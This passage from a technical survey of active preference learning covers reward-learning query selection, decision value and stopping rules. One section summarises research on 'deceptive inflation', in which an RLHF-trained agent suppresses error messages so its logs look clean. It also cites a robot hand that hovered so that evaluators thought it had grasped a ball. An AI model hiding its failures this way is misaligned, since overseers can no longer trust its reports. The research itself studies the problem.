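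Sometimes there is no preference behind the answer at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from strong evidence of a stable preference to no evidence of anything, and that researchers have no tools yet for telling where a given answer falls. This is the traveller of unknown reliability again, and more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose 60% of annotators pick reply A when they have to choose. Three different populations would produce that figure:

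| Prefer A | Prefer B | No preference | How those with no preference choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | By tossing a coin |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | Always A, because it comes first |

In the last row, everyone who has a preference prefers B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous two-way answers cannot establish even the margin between the share of people who prefer A and the share who prefer B if nobody knows how people without a preference choose. If the learner knows that people without a preference toss a fair coin, it can recover that margin, which is 20 points in each of the first two rows, but not how many people have a preference. The format of the question can impose a similar limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that two-way comparisons cannot identify the mix of hidden types in a group of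 annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more replies.

### What the person could see

A person judges what they believe happened, which may differ from what actually happened. Suppose a faster flight costs $40 more, but half of all travellers use a booking page that leaves out its $30 baggage fee, so they think it costs only $10 more. A learner unaware of the fault would take every yes to mean that an hour is worth at least $45, but a yes from someone who used the faulty page shows only that it is worth at least $15. A learner that knows about the fault but not which page this traveller used gains 0.521 bits. If it also knows the page, it gains 0.772 bits on average.

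Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the person takes a clean log as a good sign, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes the person overestimate its performance. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up value to avoid being underestimated, for instance by filling the log with detail that the person would rather not read. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the person sees, an agent that RLHF leads away from the best behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The analysis extends to DPO.

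They then asked how much a learner could recover if it knew what the person saw and what they would conclude from it. In principle, such a learner can infer the person's values from the answers, except for distinctions that never affect the person's judgement. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so even this learner cannot discover from any number of comparisons how the person would value the two cases separately. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, a learner with the correct model of the person's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the answers would leave the best behaviour undetermined.

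Later work tries to make the approach more practical, since nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every event in a complex task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a smaller set of features that people care about. They discuss an early simulation in which a robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and evaluators thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that modeled this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré show that the learner's model of the person doesn't have to match the person's concepts exactly, as long as it can represent everything the correct model could. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but have not tested the idea.

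### Which effect is larger

Knowledge raises the average gain when I(A;K|W) is larger than I(A;K), and lowers it when I(A;K|W) is smaller. In two cases the direction is clear without calculation. If K would not help someone who knew the preferences to predict the answer, it can only lower the gain. If K alone contains no information about the preferences, as with the timetable, it can only raise the gain or leave it unchanged. Chen and Waggoner prove a general version of the first rule for information measured in bits, and show that it can fail under other ways of scoring a forecast. They also prove that independent signals are complements when measured in bits, which corresponds to I(A;K) being zero in the identity.

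The change in the gain also equals I(K;W|A) − I(K;W), so knowledge makes a comparison more informative exactly when that knowledge reveals more about the person's preferences once the answer is known than before.

A customer profile can work in both directions. Suppose half the assistant's customers are business travellers, who answer perfectly, and half are holidaymakers, who answer at random. Most business travellers value an hour at more than $40, and an equal majority of holidaymakers value it at less. The profile therefore helps the assistant both to guess the preference and to read the reply. The gain from the $40 question depends on the size of those majorities:

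| Majority in each group | Gain without the profile | Average gain with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.205 bits | 0.406 bits |
| 90% | 0.242 bits | 0.235 bits |
| 95% | 0.265 bits | 0.143 bits |

With majorities of 75%, the profile doubles the gain, mainly by helping the assistant separate real answers from random ones. At 95%, it nearly halves the gain, because only business travellers give real answers and the assistant can already guess them. The two effects balance just below 90%.

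## When is an informative comparison worth asking for?

A comparison is worth a person's time only if the answer might improve what the learner does. Information gain doesn't measure this, because it counts every bit about the person's preferences equally, whether or not the learner will ever use it.

Suppose the travel assistant has a single booking to make and must choose between two flights that are identical except that one is an hour shorter and costs $40 more. If the traveller values the hour at v dollars, the shorter flight leaves them v − 40 dollars better off than the longer one. As before, v is one of eight amounts from $5 to $75, and for now the traveller answers without error.

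### Decision value

The decision value of a question is what the learner can expect from its best action after hearing the answer, minus what it can expect from its best action now:

decision value = average over answers of [max over actions of E(u | answer)] − max over actions of E(u)

E means expected value, and u means utility, a measure of how good the result is for the person. In this booking, one unit of utility is one dollar.

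The novice considers all eight amounts equally likely, so it values the hour at $40 on average and expects to gain $0 from either flight. If it asks the $40 question and hears yes, the average rises to $60, so the shorter flight is worth $20 more than the slower one. If it hears no, it books the slower flight and gains nothing. It hears yes half the time, so the question is worth $10.

The $10 question is worth less for this booking. If the answer is no, the only amount left is $5, and the assistant books the slower flight. If the answer is yes, seven amounts remain, with an average of $45, and booking the shorter flight gains $5 on average. The answer is yes seven times in eight, so the question is worth $4.38. A learner that already knows the amount is $5 or $15 will book the slower flight whatever the answer.

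| What the learner believes | Question | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight amounts, equal odds | $40 | 1 bit | $10 |
| One of the eight amounts, equal odds | $10 | 0.544 bits | $4.38 |
| $5 or $15 | $40 | 0 bits | $0 |
| $5 or $15 | $10 | 1 bit | $0 |

In the last row, the learner gains one bit, the most a two-way answer can give, but that information is worth nothing for this booking. The novice also gains one bit, which is worth the whole $10. It would still not know which of four amounts was right, but learning the exact figure would not change the booking.

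The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts that Schlaifer defined the value of information in 1959 as an expected gain in money, and that Raiffa and Schlaifer defined it in 1961 as an expected gain in utility. Ronald Howard, who published *Information Value Theory* in 1966, defined it as the most a person should pay for the information. The three definitions agree for someone who values every dollar equally, as the flight example assumes.

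### Why a free answer cannot have negative value

The proof uses the fact that a learner can always ignore an answer. Let a be the action that looks best now. After any answer, the new best action is at least as good as a under the learner's updated beliefs. These beliefs average out to the prior, so the updated value of a, averaged over the answers, equals its current value. The average value of the new best action therefore cannot be lower than the current value of a.

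De Lara and Gossner (2022) show in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that a question has zero value exactly when some action that is best now remains best after every possible answer. The slower flight meets this condition for the informed learner. No action meets it for the novice, because a yes to the $40 question rules out the slower flight and a no rules out the shorter one.

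The guarantee holds by the learner's own probabilities, so it is only as good as they are. Suppose a learner gives equal odds to $15 and $45 and trusts the traveller's answers completely. It would book the slower flight without asking, and it expects the $40 question to be worth $2.50. If the traveller in fact answers at random, half the answers will be yes, and each of these leads the learner to pay $40 for an hour worth $30 on average. The free answer costs the traveller $5 on average. The learner's odds on the two amounts may be perfectly sound, but it is wrong about how the traveller answers. If it had known that the answers were random, it would have ignored them. (The same inequality underlies the argument that a machine unsure of people's wishes does well to defer to them.)

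### More uncertainty can be worth less

A question can be worth more to a learner that is less uncertain. A learner that gives equal odds to $5, $15, $25 and $35 has 2 bits of uncertainty, but it will book the slower flight in all four cases, so even a complete account of the traveller's preferences is worth $0 to it. A learner that gives equal odds to $35 and $45 has only 1 bit of uncertainty, but the same account is worth $2.50 to it, because there is a half chance that it will learn the amount is $45, book the shorter flight and gain $5.

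Wealth and risk aversion don't give a simple rule either. LaValle found in 1968 that the value of information has no general tendency to rise or fall as a person gets richer, and Hilton found in 1981 that the same is true as a person becomes more risk-averse. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, which reports both results, adds that when questions concern different decisions, ranking them by expected utility can contradict ranking them by the price worth paying, unless the person is risk-neutral. An assistant that can ask only one question, about either the flight or the hotel, could therefore choose differently depending on which ranking it uses.

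A more dependable guide is how strongly the learner already favours one action. Delquié shows in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* that, under quite general conditions, information is most valuable, in units of utility, when the decision maker is indifferent between the available actions, and that its value falls as the preference for one of them grows. We can see this in the flight example by varying the surcharge on the flight the assistant might book. In each row below, the novice asks whether the traveller would pay that same surcharge.

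| Surcharge on the shorter flight | Lead of the better-looking flight before asking | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | 1 bit | $10 |
| $30 or $50 | $10 | 0.954 bits | $5.63 |
| $20 or $60 | $20 | 0.811 bits | $2.50 |
| $10 or $70 | $30 | 0.544 bits | $0.63 |

The novice has 3 bits of uncertainty about the traveller in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the information gain falls by a little under half, while the decision value falls by a factor of 16. As the surcharge increases from $10 to $70, the value of asking rises to a peak and then drops, which is why a search for a steady trend tends to fail.

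At the peak, even unreliable answers are worth having. In the $40 surcharge example, an answer from the traveller that is right only 55% of the time gives the novice 0.007 bits and is worth $1. An answer that is right 60% of the time gives 0.029 bits and is worth $2. Doubling the edge over a coin toss quadruples the bits but only doubles the dollars, so bits understate the value of weak evidence when the choice is close. De Lara and Gossner prove general bounds of this kind. For an undecided learner, the value of evidence that breaks the tie is roughly proportional to how far the learner's belief moves. If the best action shifts smoothly with the belief, as it might for a robot choosing how fast to move its arm, the value is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. If one action is clearly ahead, evidence too weak to change the choice has no value.

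### Which measures of information match a decision

Information gain and decision value are more closely related than these examples suggest, because they are the same for a forecaster with the logarithmic payoff described earlier. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) ask which other measures equal the value of information in some decision problem, and call those measures valid.

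They prove that a measure of the information in a piece of news is valid if and only if it has three properties. News that leaves the belief unchanged has a value of zero, the value is never negative, and the expected total from two pieces of news does not depend on which comes first. The fall in entropy after a single answer lacks the second property, because an unexpected answer can leave the learner less certain, as the traveller's surprising yes did earlier. Relative entropy, the alternative measure used in that example, has all three.

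The plain distance between the old and new belief fails the third test. Suppose a learner at 50% first hears a weak answer, which moves it to 75% or 25%, and then learns the truth. The expected movement is 0.25 for the first step and 0.375 for the second, for a total of 0.625. If it learns the truth first, it moves by 0.5, and the weak answer then adds nothing. The total depends on the order of the two answers, which could not happen for any decision if the distance measured how much the answers improve it.

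The test for measures of uncertainty is simpler. The measure must be zero when the learner is certain and must be concave, which means that hearing an answer never raises it on average. Entropy and many other functions meet both conditions, and each fits a different decision.

Frankel and Kamenica show that, when there are only two possible states of the world, entropy measures the total value of information across all future decisions of the form "act only if the probability exceeds r", with each decision weighted by 1/(r(1 − r)). News is valuable for such a decision only if it moves the belief across the threshold r. With r at 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a good deal, but moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at a threshold of 99%, so measuring information in bits gives great importance to decisions that require near-certainty.

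Information gain is therefore a sensible target only when the learner doesn't know which decisions lie ahead. Suppose the assistant will book a flight whose surcharge is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 from $10 to $70. The learner that has narrowed the amount to $5 or $15 can now use the answer to the $10 question, which was useless for the known booking. The answer is worth $2.50 if the surcharge is $10 and nothing otherwise, or 36 cents on average.

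### Choosing questions for the decision at hand

Computer scientists have built decision value into elicitation systems since at least 2000. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, by Chajewska, Koller and Parr, describes a system that repeatedly asks the question with the highest decision value and recalculates the best strategy after each reply. Choosing questions this way is computationally difficult because the system has to work out what it would recommend after each possible answer to every question it might ask.

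Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, found a shortcut for choosing questions that ask a person to pick a favourite from a set of products. A comparison is such a question with two products. They judge a set as a recommendation by the expected value of the person's favourite in it, and as a question by the expected value of the best single product the system could recommend after hearing the choice. They prove that the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about, if people choose without error and the system looks one question ahead.

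In the flight booking, for example, if the assistant shows the traveller both flights and lets them pick one, the traveller is $10 better off on average than if the assistant had chosen blindly. This equals the decision value of the $40 question. A good comparison for a decision is therefore one between options the person might actually get. The result is less exact for people who answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but Viappiani and Boutilier show that the best recommendation set is still a near-optimal question for them.

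Their method starts from any pair of products. It replaces each product with the best recommendation to make if the person picked that product, and repeats this until the pair stops changing. The method can settle on a pair that isn't the best, but with 506 products it took 0.05 seconds, while an exact search took two weeks.

Noise matters more when the options form a continuum, since two nearly identical options can both look excellent and a person can hardly choose between them. A common rule for such problems picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score. That expected score is the pair's recommendation value, and it equals the decision value only if answers contain no errors. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives the exact decision value with noise included. In their field, "knowledge gradient" means the expected rise in the score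 of the best-looking option after one more answer.

Their derivation assumes that the learner's beliefs about the scores f form a Gaussian process and that people answer by a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula based on the bell curve. If a person prefers option x₁ to option x₂, the learner's estimate for any option x changes by

[φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov(f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / s, where s = √(Var(f(x₁) − f(x₂)) + 1)

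Here τ is the expected score difference divided by s, φ is the height of the bell curve at τ, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of τ. Because of the covariance term, a win for x₁ also raises the estimate of any option x that tends to score well when x₁ beats x₂. The first factor is larger when the result is more surprising. If the learner gives x₁ an 84% chance of winning, τ is 1, and the factor is 0.29 for a win and 1.53 (in the other direction) for a loss. To compare pairs, the learner can find the highest new estimate after each possible answer and average the two, weighted by the probability of each answer.

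Wu and Gardner tested the rule on six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs, using simulated answers. Each method started with a few comparisons and then chose 100 more. With fairly reliable answers, the exact rule beat every alternative on all but one function. Even an exact decision value depends on a correct model of how people answer, though. In one case they report, the simulated answers had no errors, but the exact rule assumed noise and avoided close pairs. After 50 comparisons, it did slightly worse than the simpler rule, with a shortfall from the best possible score of 0.0191, against 0.0182 for the simpler rule.

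A robot's options are whole courses of behaviour, too many for a learner to list. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by choosing questions according to how much information the answers would give about which behaviour is best. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four kinds of food on the map, but the robot has time for only four moves, which leaves two sensible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

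The general method first draws several reward functions from the learner's current beliefs and trains a policy for each, to get a set of policies that might be best. It picks the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks the person the question with the highest information gain about that difference, rather than about their preferences as a whole.

In one simulated test, a snake-like robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the learner could ask for ratings of 20 clips. Its policy scored 2.4 points below the best one. Three other ways of picking clips, including random choice and ordinary information gain, produced policies that scored 11.8 to 13.3 points below the best. With a four-legged robot, the gap was 2.2 points, compared with 15 to 17.5 for the other methods. The learner often did better even though its reward function was no more accurate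 overall, because it had asked about the parts that affected the robot's route.

Results with comparisons were more mixed. In a driving simulator, the advantage over ordinary information gain was small. On a set of standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. It also took about 80 hours on the movement tasks, while the alternatives took 20. Lindner and colleagues point out that a reward model learned by concentrating on one decision might generalise poorly to a new environment, where things the system never asked about could matter.

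### When to stop asking

If questions cost something, a learner needs to know when to stop. Let U(b) be the expected utility of the best action under the learner's current belief b, and let V(b) be the most it can expect if it may also ask further questions at a cost of c each. It can act now and get U(b), or it can ask, pay c and carry on from its new belief. So

V(b) = the larger of U(b) and [average over answers of V(b after the answer) − c] for the best available question

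The learner should stop when U(b) is at least as large as the second quantity. If it plans to act immediately after the next answer, V equals U after that answer, so it should stop when no question has a decision value greater than its cost.

For the novice and the error-free traveller, when each question costs $1, the assistant asks the $40 question because it is worth $10. It then stops, with 2 bits of uncertainty left, because no later question can change the booking.

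A learner that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too soon. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that when no single answer can change the decision, such a learner never asks anything, even if several answers together would be valuable. This is true of the earlier learner that is 95% sure the hour is worth less than $40 and faces a traveller who errs 10% of the time. Say the hour is worth $60 on average if it is worth more than $40, and $20 on average if it is worth less. An unexpected yes raises the learner's belief that the hour is worth more than $40 to 32%, which makes the average $33. The learner still books the slower flight, so the decision value of the question is $0.

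A second yes would raise the belief to 81% and the average to $52.40. The learner would then book the shorter flight and expect to gain $12.40. The chance of two yeses in a row is 5%, so a plan to ask once, and again only after a yes, is worth 62 cents before costs. The plan uses 1.14 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if each question costs less than about 54 cents.

Boutilier's solution was to treat the whole interview as one partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays fixed throughout. The learner's actions are its questions, each with its own penalty, and its final decisions, which end the interview. The equation for V(b) above simplifies the one he set out to solve. An exact solution is infeasible when utilities can take any value, so he proposed calculating an approximate value for each type of question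 in advance, which lets the system reply quickly during the interview.

No series of questions can be worth more than learning the person's preferences outright, which for the 95% learner is worth 5% of $20, or $1. If one question costs more than that, the learner can stop without considering any plans. Chajewska and colleagues used the same quantity in their system, which stops when the loss it expects from not knowing the person's true preferences falls below a fixed threshold.

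A robot can apply a similar rule in bits. In their work on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues had a robot stop when its best question's information gain was less than the penalty for asking it. This requires someone to express the value of a person's time in bits, and the robot may keep asking after its decision is settled. If the traveller made no errors and the penalty were half a bit per question, the novice would ask three questions, and the last two could not affect the $40 booking.

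Bıyık and colleagues present their rule as optimal for a robot that maximises information gain, but it too can stop early if the robot hears each answer before deciding whether to continue. Suppose the 95% learner can ask only the $40 question, with a penalty of 0.13 bits each time. The first answer is worth 0.115 bits, less than the penalty, so the learner stops under the rule. But after an unexpected yes, a second answer would be worth 0.471 bits. If the learner asks once, and asks again only after a yes, it gains an average of 0.03 bits after penalties.

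## How do reward-learning methods choose the next question?

The eight dollar amounts in the flight example fit in a table, so a learner can calculate exactly what it should expect from each question. A robot's reward function may have six unknown weights, each of which can take any value, which makes an exact calculation impractical. Most reward-learning methods instead sample a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and score each question by what those functions predict.

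### The query loop

In the usual set-up, which Bıyık and colleagues used in their 2019 work on easy questions, every movement a robot can make has a list of features, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner can measure the features but has to find the weights, and it does so by repeating five steps:

1. Draw M sets of weights from the current belief. Each set is a complete guess about what the person wants.
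2. For every candidate comparison, work out the probability of each answer under each sample, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Turn those probabilities into a score for each candidate.
4. Ask the person the question with the highest score.
5. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and go back to step 1.

The belief in step 1 rarely has a simple formula, so methods commonly draw from it using Metropolis sampling, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time on the more probable ones. The first belief can be spread evenly or based on demonstrations. The loop ends when the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

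These methods also need a set of candidate questions to choose from. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of random movements and searched them. With 100 samples, scoring them all takes 50 million predictions per question. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) avoids the search by solving directly for the most informative pair. In medicine, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) restricts the candidates to outcomes that real patients had, so clinicians never have to compare impossible cases.

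### Information gain from samples

With M samples, the information gain of a comparison is approximately

(1/M) × the sum, over answers and samples, of P(answer | sample) × log₂[P(answer | sample) / average P(answer)]

where the average is over all the samples. The logarithm is large when one sample predicts an answer much more strongly than the others do. If every sample makes the same prediction, each logarithm is zero and so is the gain.

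Suppose a robot that carries plates has three samples. It can ask its owner to compare two movements that differ only in speed, or two that differ only in how far they keep from obstacles. In each pair, the difference is two units.

| Sample | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Chance of picking the faster movement | Chance of picking the wider path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
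| B | 2 | −1 | 98% | 12% |
| C | −2 | 1 | 2% | 88% |

On the speed question, the average chance of "faster" is 66%. Summed over both answers, samples A and B contribute 0.485 each and sample C contributes 1.412, because only C makes "slower" likely. The total is 2.382, and averaging over the three samples gives 0.79 bits. The same calculation gives 0.43 bits for the distance question, so the robot asks about speed.

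The owner's answer then changes both scores:

| | Speed question | Distance question |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.79 bits | 0.43 bits |
| After the owner picks the faster movement | 0.05 bits | 0.47 bits |
| After the owner picks the slower movement | 0.17 bits | 0.04 bits |

If the owner picks the faster movement, sample C becomes very unlikely. The remaining samples, A and B, differ only on distance, so the robot asks about that next. If the owner picks the slower movement, C has a probability of 96% and the distance question is nearly redundant. The better choice is then to repeat the speed question, to check that the first answer wasn't a mistake.

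The example keeps the same three samples and changes their weights. A real system usually draws new samples after an answer, since otherwise it would be limited to the reward functions it drew at the start.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Before 2019, a popular way to score questions was volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues had applied to robots in 2017. The volume removed is the total weight that the hypotheses lose in a Bayesian update, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

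This makes sense if people never err. Each answer then eliminates every hypothesis that contradicts it, so a question that splits the hypotheses evenly is sure to eliminate half. When answers are noisy, a question can remove weight without the learner gaining any information. If the two movements being compared are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves every weight. That removes half the volume, but rescaling then restores each weight to its previous value.

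The expected volume removed is 1 minus the sum of the squares of the average predictions. Unlike information gain, this formula has no term that subtracts the person's own noise. For a two-way question, its value can never exceed 0.5, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical options always reaches that maximum. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the best pair is so hard to find that search programs got stuck on pairs that scored slightly lower and happened to be more informative.

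Scoring by the entropy of the predicted answer has the same flaw. Ensemble disagreement, a vote among several reward models that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, has a different one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, define disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour the first option. Here are the scores for the plate-carrying robot before its first question, treating the three samples as an ensemble:

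| Score | Speed question | Distance question | Two identical movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.448 | 0.468 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 0.924 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.794 | 0.426 | 0 |

Volume removal and entropy rank the three questions in the reverse order of information gain. Disagreement gives the useless question a zero but scores the other two equally, because the samples split two to one on both and disagreement doesn't measure how strongly each sample favors an answer. If the three samples had put the chance of "faster" at 51%, 51% and 49%, disagreement would still be 0.222, while the information gain would be about 0.0003 bits.

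### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulations: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each, they generated 100 random sets of reward weights and simulated the answers. Learning the true weights was faster with information gain in all four. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on its questions, especially the early ones, where a wrong answer slows learning most. Allowing users to answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because a pair of identical options was no longer its best question, but information gain still performed better.

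They then tested both methods on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every setting, and in the two simulations they said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

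The participants ranked the features in plain language before they started, which probably made their answers more consistent than a typical user's. The study with people also didn't test random questions, so it shows that information gain improves on volume removal, but not how much a learner gains by choosing its questions instead of asking them at random.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the 2019 formula to robots and adds an assumption about which features a person will pay attention to in each question. This assumption steers the robot towards pairs that differ in the features it most needs to ask about.

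### Scoring by behaviour instead of weights

Information gain about the weights also counts uncertainty that will never affect what the robot does. The method of Lindner and colleagues avoids this, but it has to train a policy for each sampled reward function. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced a method that needs less computation. The designer supplies an alignment function, which measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter, such as how they rank a set of movements or which answers they predict. The learner then picks the question after which two reward functions drawn from its updated belief should be most similar by that measure.

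Computing this directly would require new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question. Ellis and colleagues show that samples from the current belief are enough. For each answer, the learner averages P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′) over pairs of samples w and w′, then divides the result by the average P(answer | w). The candidate's score is the sum of these values over all answers. Information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of a sample's updated probability.

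Suppose the plate-carrying robot will always work at one fixed speed, so only the weight on distance matters. Let f be 0 if two samples agree on whether to keep further from obstacles, and −1 if they don't. Before any question, two random samples disagree 44% of the time. The speed question would bring this down to 34% on average, and the distance question to 20%. The robot should ask about distance, even though the speed question has nearly twice the information gain.

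The difference matters most when a system learns in one setting and works in another. Ellis and colleagues tested three such cases with simulated answers. In the first, artificial options had 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different make of arm used the result. In the third, the system learned from comparisons of comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, and the researchers tested its model of good writing on a philosophy forum. The behaviour-based scores beat information gain in all three.

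Unexpectedly, in the Reddit test, the version built to predict answers also did better on the ranking measure than the version built for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method looks only one question ahead. The method also depends on the designer knowing roughly where the system will operate. If that guess is wrong, the learner will have skipped questions that it later needs.

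### The Gaussian shortcut

A learner can estimate information gain without samples if its belief about the weights is roughly a bell curve. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes the ideal pair as two options that score the same under the current best estimate of the weights but are as far apart as possible in their features. The equal scores make the answer hard to predict, and the distance makes the person likely to have a clear preference.

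Let p be the chance of the answer under the best estimate, and let V be the variance of the learner's belief about the reward difference between the two options. (In matrix notation V is xᵀΣx, where x is the difference in features and Σ is the covariance of the belief, so V is the belief's variance along the feature difference.) Then

information gain ≈ ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)V)

The formula comes from the Fisher information described earlier, which is p(1 − p) per answer about the reward difference. For a bell curve with variance V, an answer raises the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, from 1/V to 1/V + p(1 − p). The variance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 + p(1 − p)V. The entropy of a bell curve falls by half a bit each time its variance halves.

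| Predicted chance p | Variance V | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.5 bits |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.007 bits |
| 98% | 4 | 0.054 bits |

The prediction is 50/50 in the first two rows, in the first because the learner has too little information about the person's preference, and in the second because the person is nearly indifferent.

The shortcut is less reliable when the learner knows very little. If the learner's estimate of the reward difference is centred on zero with a variance of 4, the formula gives 0.5 bits, but the exact gain is 0.33. Above a variance of 12, the formula exceeds one bit, the maximum for a two-way answer. The error arises because p(1 − p) describes how informative the answer is at the best estimate, and the true reward difference may be far from that estimate. Liu and colleagues similarly note that methods of this family often rely on an approximation to the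 reward model that holds only locally. The error may not matter much for ranking candidate questions, since the formula still rises with V.

The Stanford course slides give the same score without the factor of one half and call it D-optimal design, its name in classical statistics. They extend it to neural networks by replacing the difference in features with the difference in gradients, which measure how much a small change in each parameter would alter the network's score for each option.

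### Uncertainty in large networks

A neural network makes step 1 of the loop much harder. It can have thousands or billions of parameters, and the covariance of a belief about them has as many entries as the square of that number. Researchers have tried several substitutes for a full belief:

- An ensemble's separately trained networks can serve as the samples, but the cost grows with every network added.
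- Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it, producing a slightly different prediction each time.
- A Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a bell curve around the result.
- Last-layer methods treat everything except the final layer as fixed, and keep a belief about that layer's weights only.

Last-layer methods again model the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the Gaussian formula applies directly. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this approach for language-model reward models, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains a final layer on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model. The weakness of these methods is that they treat the features as certain. If the earlier layers don't represent some quality that people care about, the uncertainty estimate won't account for the omission.

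The choice of substitute can decide whether active selection helps. Shin and colleagues first replaced the true reward with a constant in a set of standard robot benchmarks. In many of them the resulting policy did about as well as before, so good performance there is weak evidence that a system has learned the reward. On the five tasks where their test showed that the reward mattered, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random in four, and choosing them by ensemble information gain did so in three. With dropout, disagreement beat random choice in one task and information gain in none. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the order of the two ensemble methods could easily change.

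Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief about a small number of directions in which the whole network can change. Their method first trains the network briefly on eight comparisons and records how its parameters move. It then extracts 200 directions from that record and keeps them fixed. The belief is a bell curve over positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects, updates it after each answer. To score a question, the method draws 100 positions from the belief, converts each into a full network and applies the sample formula.

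In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs, the subspace method predicted unseen answers better than ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as a last-layer method that uses random-walk sampling. It was also faster than all of them, because its filter needs only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on every answer. A run took 12 minutes, compared with about 13 hours for the last-layer method. The ensemble took roughly five times as long as the subspace method.

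Zhou and Bıyık also ran every method with random questions. The table shows how much choosing questions by information gain improved each one, measured by its fit to unseen answers over the whole run:

| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
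| Subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The subspace method did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones. The ensemble benefited most from choosing its questions but still did worse than the subspace method. In these tasks, improving the system's belief helped more than improving its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that asks users about their preferences one criterion at a time. Results from four ways of scoring its questions differed by at most 0.04 on a five-point scale, and the paper attributes the system's performance to how well it inferred the preferences it hadn't asked about.

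The scoring rule still made some difference to Zhou and Bıyık's results. When they replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, neither the subspace method nor the last-layer method beat its own random version. Shin and colleagues favoured disagreement, but they judged each method by the final policy's performance, which also depends on policy training, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

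Nearly all the answers in Zhou and Bıyık's study came from a simulated user with a single reward function. When they used labels from a crowd of real people, no method fitted the answers well or did better than asking questions at random. They suspect that the people wanted different things, which a single bell curve can't represent. They have not tested the method on reward models the size of a large language model.

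### Choosing a batch

The loop asks one question at a time, so the person has to wait between questions and several people can't answer at once. Many systems therefore choose a batch of questions before they receive any answers. They can't just take the highest-scoring questions, because some of these may be the near-copies described earlier.

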